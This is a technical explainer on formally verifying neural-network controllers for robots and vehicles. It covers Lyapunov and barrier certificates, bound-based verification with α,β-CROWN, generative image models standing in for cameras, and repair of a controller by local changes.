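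Real actuators have limits, which make the region of attraction finite. Suppose u must stay between −1 and 1. With an exact estimate, the state x = 5 stays at 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, while x = 6 moves to 6.2 and keeps moving away from the target. With c = 1, V still falls at every state with x between −5 and 5 except the target. The disc x² + e² < 25 is therefore certified as part of the region of attraction, and no larger disc around the target lies inside that region.

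### What the verifier has to check

Verifiers work on regions with explicit bounds, so the designer first chooses a box B around the target. Earlier methods proved the decrease condition over all of B, then took the largest set of the form V < ρ that fitted inside it. Suppose B in the example extends from −6 to 6 in both directions. The proof over B fails because V rises from 36 to 38.44 at (6, 0), even though the disc of radius 5 is a valid region.

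Yang and colleagues changed the condition. For every state in B, one of two things must hold:

- V(s) ≥ ρ, so the state lies outside the region they claim; or
- V falls by the required amount and the next state is still in B.

With ρ = 25, the state (6, 0) passes because V is 36 there, which is above ρ. The certified region is now the part of the box B where V < ρ, and it may reach the box's edges. The paper's example is a system that moves every state 10% closer to the target, with V = x₁² + x₂² and a square box of side 2. The older procedure certifies only the inscribed circle, whose area is 3.14, while the new one certifies the whole square.

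For the drone, training with the older condition failed because a search could always find another violation. With the new condition, training soon reached a point where the search found none.

### The training loop

The estimator, which control engineers call an observer, predicts the next state from the known dynamics f and then corrects the prediction with a neural network φ:

x̂⁺ = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0)

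Here y is the sensor reading and h(x̂) is the reading the sensor would give if the estimate were right. When the two agree, the last two terms cancel, so an exact estimate stays exact. The controller is a second network that receives both x̂ and y, so its output can differ between true states that share the same estimate. In the two main experiments with estimators, V is a quadratic function with learned coefficients, like the one in the example. The networks are tiny, with two or three hidden layers of eight neurons each.

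Each round of the loop has three steps.

1. Find the lowest value of V on the edge of B and multiply it by a factor above 1 to get ρ.
2. Scatter states across B and move each one repeatedly in the direction in which its violation grows fastest, returning it to B if it leaves. Add the resulting states to a growing list.
3. Adjust the weights of the controller and estimator and the coefficients of V by gradient descent, to reduce a loss computed over the list.

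The violation at a state s is the smaller of two numbers, or zero if the smaller one is negative. The first is ρ − V(s). The second is the sum of the amount by which V(s⁺) exceeds its permitted value and a weighted measure of how far s⁺ lies outside B. At (6, 0) in the example, ρ − V is −11, so the state contributes nothing to the loss.

The loss has three more terms. The first pulls selected states into the certified region, because training could otherwise meet the condition trivially by making V so large that almost no state has V < ρ. The second keeps the weights small, so that the networks vary less steeply and the final proof is easier. The third penalises the estimator's error in predicting the next state. Yang and colleagues found that training easily diverged without this third term.

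Step 2 is a falsifier that uses gradient search, whereas several earlier methods ran a verifier in every round. Some of those methods used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which extend the SAT solvers used in program sketching to formulas about real numbers. The solver searches for a state that violates the condition, and an answer of "unsatisfiable" proves that none exists. These solvers work poorly when the controller, estimator, dynamics and V all appear in one formula. Mixed-integer programming, which represents the on-off switching of each neuron by an integer variable, can handle larger networks but requires piecewise linear dynamics. Gradient search needs only derivatives, which a graphics processor can compute for thousands of states at once. Yang and colleagues found that its counterexamples were good enough to guide training, so they had to run a verifier only afterwards.

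### Proof by bounds and splitting

The final proof uses α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier. Given a box of states, it computes a lower bound on the quantity of interest that holds everywhere in the box. If that bound is high enough, it proves the condition for the whole box. Otherwise the verifier splits the box into smaller ones and repeats the computation on each, a procedure known as branch-and-bound.

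The example shows why cutting helps. With c = 1, V falls in one step by 0.51x² + 0.7xe + 0.5e². On the box with x from 1 to 1.25 and e from −1.25 to −1, the first term is at least 0.51, the second at least −1.094 and the third at least 0.5, so the sum is at least −0.084. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove that V falls, although the true minimum of the sum is 0.31. The bound is loose because it uses the smallest x in the first term and the largest x in the second. Cutting both sides in half gives four boxes with lower bounds between 0.12 and 0.18, which proves that V falls everywhere in the original box.

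α,β-CROWN starts with better bounds than these because it works with straight lines instead of single numbers. Many neurons compute max(0, z), for example. For inputs from −1 to 3, that function lies below the line 0.75z + 0.75 and above the line 0. Combining such lines layer by layer gives bounds on the final output that still depend on the original state, so less information about shared variables gets lost.

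The proof is hardest near the target, where V and its decrease both approach zero and even a slightly loose bound fails, so Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts at the target. They find the largest region they can certify by bisection on ρ, repeating the verification for each value.

### The certified systems

The controller must balance the pendulum upright using a sensor that measures only its angle, so the estimator must infer its speed. The motor can exert only a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so it cannot lift the pendulum from rest at more than about 19 degrees from upright. Verification took 94 seconds.

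The drone moves in a vertical plane and must stay one metre above the ground. Its lidar measures distance along six rays, spread over 27 degrees to either side and cut off at 5 metres. The system has eight state variables, which are height, tilt, their rates of change and the estimation error for each. Verification took 8.9 hours.

According to Yang and colleagues, these were the first formal proofs for neural controllers that depend on an estimator, so they had no earlier verification times to compare with theirs. They did compare verifiers on controllers that receive the exact state. Those controllers were trained with a 2023 method by Wu and colleagues, whose own verifier uses mixed-integer programming.

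| System | State variables | Earlier verifier | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 448 s | 129 s |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 1,935 s | 217 s |

Start-up accounts for most of the pendulum time. For the aircraft in the last row, Yang and colleagues discovered that the earlier code had skipped part of the region it was meant to check, which is a reason for caution about proofs by software. They timed both verifiers on the same reduced region. They also found that the earlier method could not train a model for the aircraft after its developers corrected the code.

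### Training for an easier proof

The drone's networks took 7.5 minutes to train, so nearly all the time went into the proof. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, attribute this to training on counterexamples. Training on individual states removes violations but does not tighten the bounds that the verifier later computes.

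Their method instead divides B into small boxes and trains on an upper bound on the violation in each one, computed by the same kind of calculation that α,β-CROWN uses. The bound is differentiable, so gradient descent can lower it. After each pass through the data, the program splits every box whose bound is still positive, along the dimension that reduces the loss most. Because the bound can exceed the actual violation, a box can count as a failure even if it contains no violating state, like the one above with the bound of −0.084. Training then adjusts the networks until the bound is low enough or the box is small enough.

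For the drone with lidar, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to about 20 million. At the end of training, 94% of them needed no further splitting. α,β-CROWN completed the proof after examining about 2.7 billion boxes.

| Drone with lidar | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 7.5 min | 2.0 h |
| Verification | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |
| Total | 9.0 h | 2.8 h |
| Volume of certified region | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

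The verification time depends on starting α,β-CROWN from the boxes from training. When it started from the undivided box, it had not finished after 12 hours. The advantage in total time also disappears on a smaller problem, a drone that knows its exact state. Verification fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, but longer training raised the total from 1.24 hours to 1.51. The certified region was 16 times larger.

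For the lidar drone, the box B has a volume of about 0.001, so the first region fills one part in 150,000 of it and the second about one part in 900. In eight dimensions, volume shrinks very quickly as the sides get shorter. Reducing every side of B to 23% of its length would give the first volume, and reducing every side to 43% would give the second. So the 164-fold increase in volume corresponds to a region a little less than twice as wide in each direction. Both regions are small in practical terms, since B itself extends only 10 centimetres above and below the target height.

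The two papers also describe the test systems differently. Shi and colleagues use four lidar rays instead of six and a larger box for the pendulum, so the comparison may not be exact.

### Barrier functions

Many specifications do not require the system to settle at a target. A vehicle that only has to avoid unsafe states, for example, needs a weaker certificate called a barrier function. This function, b, is negative at every unsafe state, and the proof shows that a system that starts with b at zero or more can always keep it at zero or more.

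Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, learn such functions for systems with disturbances. For every state x with b(x) ≥ 0, there must be a permitted input u such that

b(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)b(x) + L·w

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1, w is the size of the largest disturbance, and L is the most that b can change per unit of distance. Without disturbances and with γ = 0.9, a state where b = 1 may move to one where b = 0.1 but no lower. A disturbance can reduce b by at most L·w, so the last term ensures that b stays at zero or above.

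The condition requires only that a suitable input exist. Shakhesi and colleagues use a neural controller to help train b, then discard the controller. In operation, an ordinary controller proposes a command, and an optimiser finds the nearest one that satisfies the condition.

Their verifier also splits boxes. It finds the best input for the state at the midpoint of a box and checks whether that input works for the whole box. If it doesn't, the verifier cuts the box in two. If no input works at the midpoint, and b is not negative there, the midpoint is a counterexample and goes into the training data. The verifier also returns the midpoint when a box becomes too small to split, so it may reject a valid barrier function, but it never accepts an invalid one.

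On a laptop, the loop took about 8 minutes for a system with two state variables and about 12 minutes for a pole on a cart, where the pole had to stay within 45 degrees of upright. The cart and pole have four state variables, but the problem effectively has only two, because the safety requirement, the learned function and the pole's motion don't depend on the cart's position or speed.

Shakhesi and colleagues chose a quadratic polynomial for the learned function to keep the optimiser fast. For a pole that is momentarily still, the function certifies tilts of up to 44 degrees to one side but only 30 to the other. The cart and pole behave the same way in both directions, so this asymmetry comes from the learned function, and the function's mirror image must be valid too.

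### When the dynamics come from data

All these proofs need the dynamics f. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, recover f from measurements before they train a controller and a Lyapunov function. They assume that the equations of motion are weighted sums of known terms, such as x₁x₃ or u, with unknown weights. If the measurements are noise-free and varied enough, they can compute the weights exactly with linear algebra. For noisy data, they use a stricter condition that must hold for every set of weights consistent with the data.

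They train on random states, counterexamples from fast searches, and counterexamples from the dReal SMT solver. They propose three fast search methods, which can work separately or together.

- Gradient search works as in Yang and colleagues' loop.
- A generator network learns to turn random numbers into states with large violations.
- A particle swarm moves many points at once, drawing each towards the worst violation it has met and the worst that any point has met. It needs no derivatives, so it still works where the networks' output is nearly flat.

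Once the searches come up empty, dReal checks the conditions over the whole box, and any failure it finds restarts the training.

They applied the loop to two systems with three state variables each. One was the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, which they identified from 300 samples. The other was an iron ball suspended below an electromagnet, which they identified from 50 samples, with the voltage kept within 2 volts of its resting value. Gradient search was enough for the Lorenz system, but they added the particle swarm for the magnet. dReal verified both systems, but only outside a small ball of states around the target, where dReal's interval bounds always include zero.

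Inside that ball, Hu and colleagues approximate the system by a linear one and bound the approximation error. Their argument works if the ball's radius is below a threshold. The radius was 0.1 for the Lorenz system, with a calculated threshold of 0.83, and 0.04 for the magnet, with a threshold of 0.062. The threshold depends on how strongly the system curves, which they estimate by taking the largest value over many sampled points. That value can be too low, so the final certificate relies on an unproven estimate as well as a solver's proof. For the magnet, an underestimate by a factor of 1.6 would invalidate the result, while the Lorenz system has a much wider margin. They also sample only within the ball, although the argument relies on the same bound somewhat outside it.

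### The need for a known sensor equation

Shakhesi's and Hu's controllers receive the exact state. Yang's and Shi's must estimate it from a few sensor readings, each related to the state by a short formula. For the lidar, each reading is the height divided by the cosine of an angle, capped at 5 metres. α,β-CROWN needs this formula because it computes bounds through the whole chain from state to reading, estimate, command and next state. There is no such formula for a camera, and Yang and colleagues leave images and point clouds to future work. The same verifier can handle images if a generative network replaces the camera, as the next section describes. The number of state variables also limits all of these methods.

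The estimator proofs also assume that the sensor obeys its formula exactly and that the only uncertainty is where the system starts. They leave out disturbances like the glare and rain in the braking example. Suppose a small constant fault in the sensor changes the one-variable estimator's error to e⁺ = 0.5e + 0.1. The error then settles at 0.2 instead of zero, and x settles at −0.33. The system remains stable, but it no longer reaches its target, and V rises from zero as soon as the system leaves the target. A proof for a camera would have to allow for errors that, like this one, do not fade as the estimator runs, and that also vary with the scene.

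## Training a camera-based controller with a generative image model

When no formula is known for the images a camera produces, a neural network that generates images can provide one. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, use such a network both to train a controller and to verify it. Their controller is a single network that maps each image directly to a command, without an intermediate estimate of the state. The camera c produces an image c(x, e) from the state x and the environment conditions e, and the controller π computes the command u = π(c(x, e)). The dynamics f are known, but c is not.

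### A generator in place of the camera

The stand-in is a function g(x, z), called the generator, that takes a state x and a short vector z of random numbers and returns an image. The state determines, for example, where the lane markings appear, and z accounts for other variation between images taken in the same state, such as the light or the texture of the road. Katz, Corso and colleagues proposed this substitution for checking controllers after training in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022). Ma and colleagues also use it during training.

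The generator is a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) trained on pairs of states and real images. A second network, the discriminator, receives real and generated images along with their states and learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. Training adjusts the generator's weights to make the discriminator err more often. The discriminator is needed only during training.

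Feeding the generator's output into the controller gives one larger network that maps x and z to the command. In the road and runway experiments, the images are 8 by 16 pixels and z has 10 components, each between −1 and 1. A verifier therefore has to handle only the 10 components of z and a few state variables, instead of 128 free pixels.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier from the previous section, computes bounds on the command that hold for every z in this range. The dynamics turn those bounds into a box that contains all possible next states, and the calculation repeats from that box. Suppose a car is 0.30 metres to the right of the lane centre, and each command shifts it sideways by u metres. If the bounds on u over all generated images are −0.06 and −0.01, the next position is between 0.24 and 0.29 metres. For that whole interval, the bounds might be −0.06 and 0, which puts the following position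 between 0.18 and 0.29 metres. The run is proved safe up to step K if every box until then lies inside the lane.

The calculation allows a different z at every step, so the light could change from one image to the next. This is more cautious than the landing aircraft analysis, which held conditions constant throughout a run, but it also makes the boxes grow faster.

### From an anchor controller to a verifiable one

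Training starts with a controller that already works in practice. For the road and runway tasks, Ma and colleagues train it by imitation: the network learns to reproduce the commands of a hand-tuned PID controller, a standard design that steers according to the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change. For a drone, they use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network to earn a higher reward in simulation. The result is the anchor controller. Further training then makes it easier to verify, with the loss

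λ₁ · L_perf + λ₂ · L_safety

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The performance term L_perf keeps the controller close to its original behaviour, or for the drone keeps its reward high. The safety term applies to one starting state at a time:

L_safety = (|upper bound| + |lower bound|) / (K − 1)

The verifier computes the bounds for a safety score, such as the distance from the lane centre, over K steps. If the bounds are −0.2 and 0.6 metres for K = 11, the loss is 0.8/10 = 0.08. Gradient descent can reduce these bounds directly, as in Shi and colleagues' training for the lidar drone.

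This loss keeps pulling both bounds towards the lane centre even when they are well inside the lane, whereas the loss in Yang and colleagues' loop falls to zero once the requirement is met. The performance term therefore has to keep the controller near its anchor.

The horizon starts short and grows in stages, which Ma and colleagues report makes training more stable. This may be because the boxes widen with every step, so bounds over a long horizon would at first be too loose to show which weight changes would help.

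### Hard states as training data

Ma and colleagues keep random starting states in one collection and the hardest states, those with the largest safety loss, in a priority queue ordered by difficulty. During a warm-up period, the hardest few percent of each training batch move into the queue, and new random states replace them in the first collection. After that, each batch takes a fixed share of its states from the queue and the rest at random.

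The draws from the queue favour the hardest states. Each state gets a score η, which is its safety loss plus the amount by which either bound exceeds the permitted distance β, and a weight

w = exp(αη)

where α sets how strongly difficulty counts. (It has no connection with the α in the verifier's name.) Take β = 1 metre, K = 11 and α = 2. The state above, with bounds of −0.2 and 0.6, has η = 0.08. A state with bounds of −0.3 and 1.4 has a loss of 0.17 and exceeds the limit by 0.4, so η = 0.57. Its weight is exp(2 × 0.49), or about 2.7 times the other's, and it is 2.7 times as likely to be the first one drawn.

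These hard states serve as counterexamples by directing training to where the current candidate does worst. But a state enters the queue because its bounds are wide, even if no run from it leaves the lane. The second state in the example may be dangerous for some sequence of images. It may also be safe, with bounds that are wide only because they are loose or cover generated images that no camera would record. In all these cases, training aims to shrink the bounds, as in Shi and colleagues' method.

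The queue also differs from the list in CEGIS because it has a fixed size and states can drop out of it. When the controller improves on one state, a harder one may replace it, and the procedure does not check the first state again until the final verification.

### The semi-probabilistic guarantee

For the final check, Ma and colleagues draw 2,000 starting states at random and run the verifier from each. A starting state passes only if the run is safe for every image the generator can produce. They call the result semi-probabilistic because it accounts for all of these images but only a sample of starting states.

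If v of N sampled states pass, then with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

v/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, as in the perception contracts. For N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, it is √(ln(40)/4,000) ≈ 0.0304, a margin of about 3 percentage points. If all 2,000 states pass, the certified rate is 97%, and if 1,800 pass, it is 87%. Reducing the margin to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 1.8 million states.

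The formula is needlessly cautious when every sampled state passes. If 99.85% of starting states could be verified, a sample of 2,000 would contain no failures only 5% of the time, so a perfect score supports a lower bound of 99.85% at the same confidence. The formula is useful when one curve shows results for several horizons. A state that passes for 20 steps also passes for 10, and for nested results like these, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same 3-point margin for all horizons at once.

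Starting from single points keeps the first boxes small, so the bounds stay tighter than they would for a whole region. But the proof does not cover states between the sampled ones, and the guarantee, like a conformance figure, holds only for starting states drawn from the same distribution as the sample. The guarantee also covers only the first K steps, whereas the stability proofs for the pendulum and the lidar drone have no time limit.

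### Four test beds

| Test bed | State-image pairs | Image size | Verified requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing in X-Plane | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | within 12.5 m of the centreline |
| Car in CARLA | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | within 1 m of the lane centre |
| 1:10 scale car in a miniature city | 400 | 8 × 16 | within 1 m of the lane centre |
| Drone in the AirSim simulator | 20,000 | 64 × 64 | altitude 0.2–15 m, roll and pitch up to 1.2 radians |

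All images are greyscale. The miniature city is a physical model with a real car and camera, and people determined the state for each of its 400 images by hand. Ma and colleagues used these images to fine-tune the generator from the CARLA experiment rather than train a new one.

They compared their controllers with controllers from three existing methods for safe reinforcement learning. RESPO repeatedly estimates reachable sets during training. SAC-RCBF adds a layer that uses barrier functions to correct unsafe commands. VSRL verifies the controller over a growing horizon during training, but it has to cover the network's entire input space, and its training failed completely on the drone's 4,096-pixel images.

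In 100 runs of 200 steps each, the new controllers maintained a high average reward on all four test beds, and on the drone they did much better than the alternatives. In Ma and colleagues' plot of certified probability against the horizon K, their method's bounds are well above those of the three other methods. They also tried replacing the cGAN with a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise, but in X-Plane the cGAN led to higher rewards and better bounds.

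Some of the requirements are weak. Boeing wanted its taxiing aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and the limit here is more than eight times as wide. For the model car, a metre corresponds to 10 metres at full scale, unless the figure has already been scaled. The drone hovers in front of an obstacle and has to avoid it, but Ma and colleagues list safety properties that limit only its altitude and tilt, so it could satisfy both limits and still hit the obstacle.

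### How close the generated images are to real ones

The guarantee carries over to the real camera only under an assumption about the generator: for every state x and all conditions e, there must be some z for which

‖c(x, e) − g(x, z)‖ ≤ ε

In words, every real image lies within a distance ε of a generated one. If the verifier covers all images within ε of a generated image, it also covers all real images, and the safety proof follows the same step-by-step argument as for perception contracts. The generator with its margin ε is in effect a perception contract for images instead of estimates.

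Ma and colleagues tested the assumption on images left out of the generators' training data, using generators with between 2 and 64 components in z. For each image, they searched for the z that gave the closest generated image and recorded the mean squared error over the pixels. The average error fell quickly as the number of components increased, and vectors with fairly few components gave good approximations. They describe the test as pessimistic because the search might miss the best z.

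An average error cannot establish a bound that every image has to meet. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 test images have an error of 0.001 and one has an error of 0.1. The average is only 0.0011. For images of 128 pixels, the typical distance is √(128 × 0.001) = 0.36, but ε would have to be at least √(128 × 0.1) = 3.6 to include the worst image. Adversarial training makes such outliers more likely, because a generator can produce convincing images but no images of a rare kind. The search may also have understated the error, because the verifier considers only values of z between −1 and 1, and the description of the test does not mention keeping the search within that range.

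The paper never gives a value for ε, and its account of the experiments does not mention enlarging the set of images by any margin. Without a measured ε, the certified probabilities apply to a vehicle whose camera images come from the generator, and to the real vehicle only to the extent that the generator covers what the real camera records.

Some of the states that count as safe also lie outside the generator's training data. The X-Plane images come from positions up to 10 metres from the centreline, but the safety limit is 12.5 metres. For CARLA, the images come from positions up to 0.8 metres from the lane centre, and the limit is 1 metre. A reachable box that extends beyond the training range therefore depends on images the generator has to extrapolate, in the states where the vehicle is closest to failure.

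Adding components to z would not by itself solve the problem. A generator that could produce every possible image would satisfy the assumption with ε = 0, but the verifier would then have to cover the whole pixel space again. Perception contracts involve the same conflict between conformance and correctness. Engineers could measure conformance here too, by fixing ε in advance and finding the share of new real images that lie within ε of a generated one. The theorem requires all real images to lie that close, but the share would show how far the assumption is from being true.

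### Geometric camera models

When engineers know how an image is drawn, they can calculate bounds on it instead of learning a generator. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) do this for scenes made of a few rigid objects in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. They point out that reachable sets based on learned generators may miss some real behaviour, which is the risk that remains when ε is not measured.

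The method first separates the scene into a background and a set of objects, each with a mask that marks its pixels. Each object moves in the image according to a simple function of the state. In one example, Acrobot, two linked arms swing from a fixed point. The first arm rotates about that point, and the second rotates by its own angle and shifts with the end of the first. If the first angle lies between 45 and 50 degrees and the second between 10 and 13, the method computes an upper and a lower bound on every pixel over that range. The bounds are linear functions of the rotation and shift, so they retain some information about how the pixels change together.

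The method then puts the objects back together with the standard rule for layering pictures. For one object in front of a background, the rule is

pixel = (1 − m) · background + m · object

where m is the share of the pixel that the object covers. Suppose a black arm (0) moves in front of a white background (1), and m is between 0.2 and 0.7 over the range of angles. The pixel's brightness is then between 0.3 and 0.8. From these bounds, a verifier computes the next set of states as it does with a generator.

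Estornell and colleagues prove that the resulting sets contain every state the system can reach, without an assumption like Ma's about nearby images. Their method instead needs an exact description of the scene, which someone has to prepare once for each environment. They tested it on Acrobot, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, all plain shapes that a short program draws. They consider only movement, though the same mathematics would also cover changes in brightness and contrast. A street with shadows, rain and unfamiliar vehicles has no exact description of this kind, and images like these are the reason for learning a generator.

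### World models without a random vector

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues keep the learned generator but remove z. Their world model produces exactly one 96-by-96-pixel image for each state. They argue that z has no physical meaning, so its range has to be wide, which makes the verifier consider many images that the camera would never produce.

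The world model learns by minimising a loss with two terms. The first compares the generated image with the real one and gives more weight to the pixels that influence the controller. The program finds these pixels by covering one small patch of the image at a time and recording how much the controller's command changes. The second term penalises any difference between the controller's commands for the two images.

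| System | Command error, cGAN | Command error, world model | Robustness interval, cGAN | Robustness interval, world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.064 | 0.014 | 0.963 | 0.014 |
| Car on a hill | 0.311 | 0.018 | 0.322 | 0.173 |
| Pendulum | 0.020 | 0.013 | 1.533 | 0.793 |
| Braking car (CARLA) | 0.123 | 0.025 | 1.832 | 0.477 |

The last two columns give the average width of the verifier's interval for the robustness value, computed from the same starting boxes for both models. A narrower interval is more likely to lie entirely above or below zero, which settles whether the system is safe.

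The world model performs better throughout, but the comparison favors it. Geng and colleagues define the camera image as a function of the state alone, so z has no changes in light or weather to represent and can only add noise. Ma and colleagues collected their CARLA images in several towns and under different conditions. A model that returns one image per state would have to blend these variations into a single image, and verification would not cover the others. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may fail under large changes in lighting, and that their certificates hold only for the loop that contains the model.

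The results also cast doubt on pixel distance as a measure of how well a stand-in works. Without the second term of the loss, the world model for the car on a hill reproduced the images far more accurately than the cGAN, yet the car's simulated path was off by 3.05% of the range of states, compared with 3.52% for the cGAN. With the second term, the images were slightly worse, but the path was off by only 0.07%. A small ε is therefore weak evidence of an accurate path unless the controller also responds only slightly to the remaining differences in the images.

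Geng and colleagues try to cover the whole set of starting states instead of sampling it, using branch-and-bound to split boxes whose robustness interval contains zero. The image and the controller, rather than the dynamics, account for 36% to 62% of the looseness in the interval, depending on the system, when the boxes have sides 1% as long as the full set's, and for 83% to 96% when the sides are 10% as long. This supports Ma and colleagues' choice to start from single points.

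Cutting a box of starting states where the robustness value changes most works badly for the pole on a cart, because the cart's speed hardly affects whether the pole stays up but changes where the cart appears in later images. Geng and colleagues instead simulate a run from the centre of each half of a possible cut and choose the cut for which the two runs' commands differ most. Within 800 seconds, this left 8% of the starting states undecided, compared with 63% for the other rule. For the braking car, 56% remained undecided even with this rule.

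The world model would be awkward to use in a training loop like Ma's because its loss depends on how a particular controller responds to each image. When training changes the controller, the pixels that matter may change too, and the model would then need refitting. A generator trained only on images can stay the same.

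## Repairing a controller by local changes

When a verifier cannot prove a controller safe, the methods of the last two sections train the network further. Training adjusts weights that affect the command in many states, so fixing one failure can cause another. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, instead use the failed proof to identify which decisions must change, and change only those. They call their method ReachECO, after the engineering change orders that circuit designers use to patch existing circuits.

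### Decisions that come too late

The car in the first section's braking example drives at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 10 metres to stop. Suppose its controller decides once a second whether to drive on or brake, and it drives on at 28, 18 and 8 metres from the obstacle. The car crashes within a second of the decision at 8 metres, but braking then would have been too late to prevent the collision. Braking at 18 metres would have stopped the car 8 metres short of the obstacle.

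| State at the decision | After 1 s of driving on | After 1 s of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 18 m, 10 m/s | 8 m, 10 m/s | 10.5 m, 5 m/s |
| 10.5 m, 5 m/s | 5.5 m, 5 m/s | 8 m, stopped |
| 8 m, 10 m/s | collision | 0.5 m, 5 m/s |
| 0.5 m, 5 m/s | collision | collision |

A repair with only a one-second lookahead would detect no problem at 18 metres. It would switch to braking at 8 metres, which would delay the collision by about 0.3 seconds.

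Changing a controller's decision does not help in states from which no available action can prevent an eventual violation. Kresse and colleagues call the set of such states the losing set. Roboticists also use the term inevitable collision states, which *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines as states from which every feasible path passes through a forbidden state. The aircraft controller in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) takes no action when another aircraft is at almost the same height and about to arrive, because any manoeuvre would be futile.

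If the designer knows the losing set, looking one step ahead is enough, because a safe controller only has to avoid entering that set. For the braking car, the set contains every state whose distance is at most v²/10. Most systems have no such formula. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) proposes a learned substitute called a "safety critic" to avoid computationally intensive simulations during repair. The critic can be wrong, and the algorithm repairs it together with the controller. The paper leaves experiments to future work. ReachECO instead builds up part of the losing set by proof as it runs.

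### A controller made of cells

ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes, called cells, and assign one action to each. Kresse and colleagues use a kind of network that Kresse and Lampert developed for small, fast hardware (*Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, 2025). The network computes a command in three steps.

1. Compare each measurement with a series of thresholds and write a 1 for each threshold it reaches. With thresholds at 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres, a distance of 18 metres gives 1110, and so does every other distance from 15 up to 20.
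2. Pass these bits through layers of small lookup tables. Each table reads six bits and returns one, so 64 stored bits describe it completely.
3. Count the ones in the last layer and look up the command that belongs to that count.

A lookup table is not differentiable, so training uses approximate gradients, but the trained controller is exactly a Boolean circuit. Its command is constant within each cell, so a verifier can read the command directly instead of computing bounds on a network's output.

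Kresse and Lampert used the coarse inputs to train controllers for five simulated robots that have to walk, hop or run. The controllers' scores were comparable to those of standard networks on four of the robots, but on the fifth the median score was 7,500 instead of 11,500.

### The repair algorithm

ReachECO alternates between computing reachable sets forwards and searching backwards for a place to intervene.

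1. **Forward reachability:** Start with boxes that cover the starting states, each within a single cell. For each box, compute a larger box that contains every state at the next decision, and bounds on all the states in between. Split the new box wherever it crosses a cell border.
2. **Collecting failures:** Put a box on the list of failures if the states in between touch the unsafe set, or if the next box touches the recorded part of the losing set.
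3. **Searching for a continuation:** For each failing box, look for actions that keep the system safe for h steps, starting with h = 1.
4. **Stepping back:** If no such actions exist, go back to the box from which the failing one came, increase h by one and search again.
5. **Choosing actions:** Once every failure has a safe continuation, choose one action per cell so that all the continuations work together.
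6. **Resuming:** Return to step 1 at the earliest time that the changes affect.

The search in step 3 resembles a game against the system's uncertainty. For h = 2, it must find an action that is safe to take from the failing box, and then another safe action for each box that may follow. The second action can depend on which box follows.

In the braking example, forward reachability first fails at 8 metres. Braking is safe there for one step, so the algorithm changes the action to braking and continues. Reachability fails again at 0.5 metres, where both actions end in a collision. The algorithm records this state as losing and steps back to 8 metres with h = 2. Both actions fail there too, so it records that state as losing and steps back to 18 metres with h = 3. Braking works there, because the car reaches 10.5 metres at 5 m/s and can then stop. The change at 8 metres is no longer needed,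 and the algorithm finishes by discarding changes in cells that the repaired controller never visits.

The algorithm records a box as losing only if, for every allowed repair action, all the next boxes lie entirely within states already recorded as unsafe or losing. Loose bounds make the next boxes larger and this condition harder to meet, so the algorithm records too few losing states. But a state also counts as losing if only an action missing from the repair list could save the system.

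To save time, forward reachability merges boxes that fall in the same cell, which can create false alarms. When a merged box fails, ReachECO repeats the step without merging. If the failure disappears, the algorithm discards the false alarm and stops merging at that point.

### Conflicts between repairs

Two failing boxes may need different actions in the same cell. For example, a car might have to steer left around an obstacle from some states in the cell and right from others, but the controller cannot distinguish between these states.

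ReachECO keeps every safe continuation its search finds, which gives it more ways to reconcile a new repair with earlier ones. It passes these continuations and the requirements from earlier repairs to a constraint solver, which picks one action per cell. The solver searches for a solution close to the original controller and, after 60 seconds, returns the best one found so far.

If no choice satisfies all the requirements, the algorithm steps back again from one of the conflicting boxes, because an earlier change may keep the car from reaching the cell where they conflict. A requirement that begins at the starting time cannot move earlier, so the algorithm never discards it, though it may discard others to satisfy it.

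The repair then becomes a small addition to the circuit. To recognise distances from 15 to 20 metres, the patch only has to check that the bit for 15 is 1 and the bit for 20 is 0. If every measurement falls within a repaired cell's range, the patch adds a stored correction to the count from the last layer. Otherwise it adds zero, leaving the original command unchanged.

### Guarantees and the answer "unknown"

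Kresse and colleagues prove three properties:

- **Soundness:** If ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the starting set reaches an unsafe state within the stated number of steps. The guarantee has no time limit if the reachable boxes at one step all lie within those of the step before.
- **Termination:** The algorithm always stops, provided that there are finitely many cells, repair actions and steps, and that the solver finds a joint choice whenever one exists.
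- **Completeness:** Suppose the search tries every action, and some controller with the same cells would pass the verifier's checks, including those against the final recorded losing set. ReachECO then returns a certified controller.

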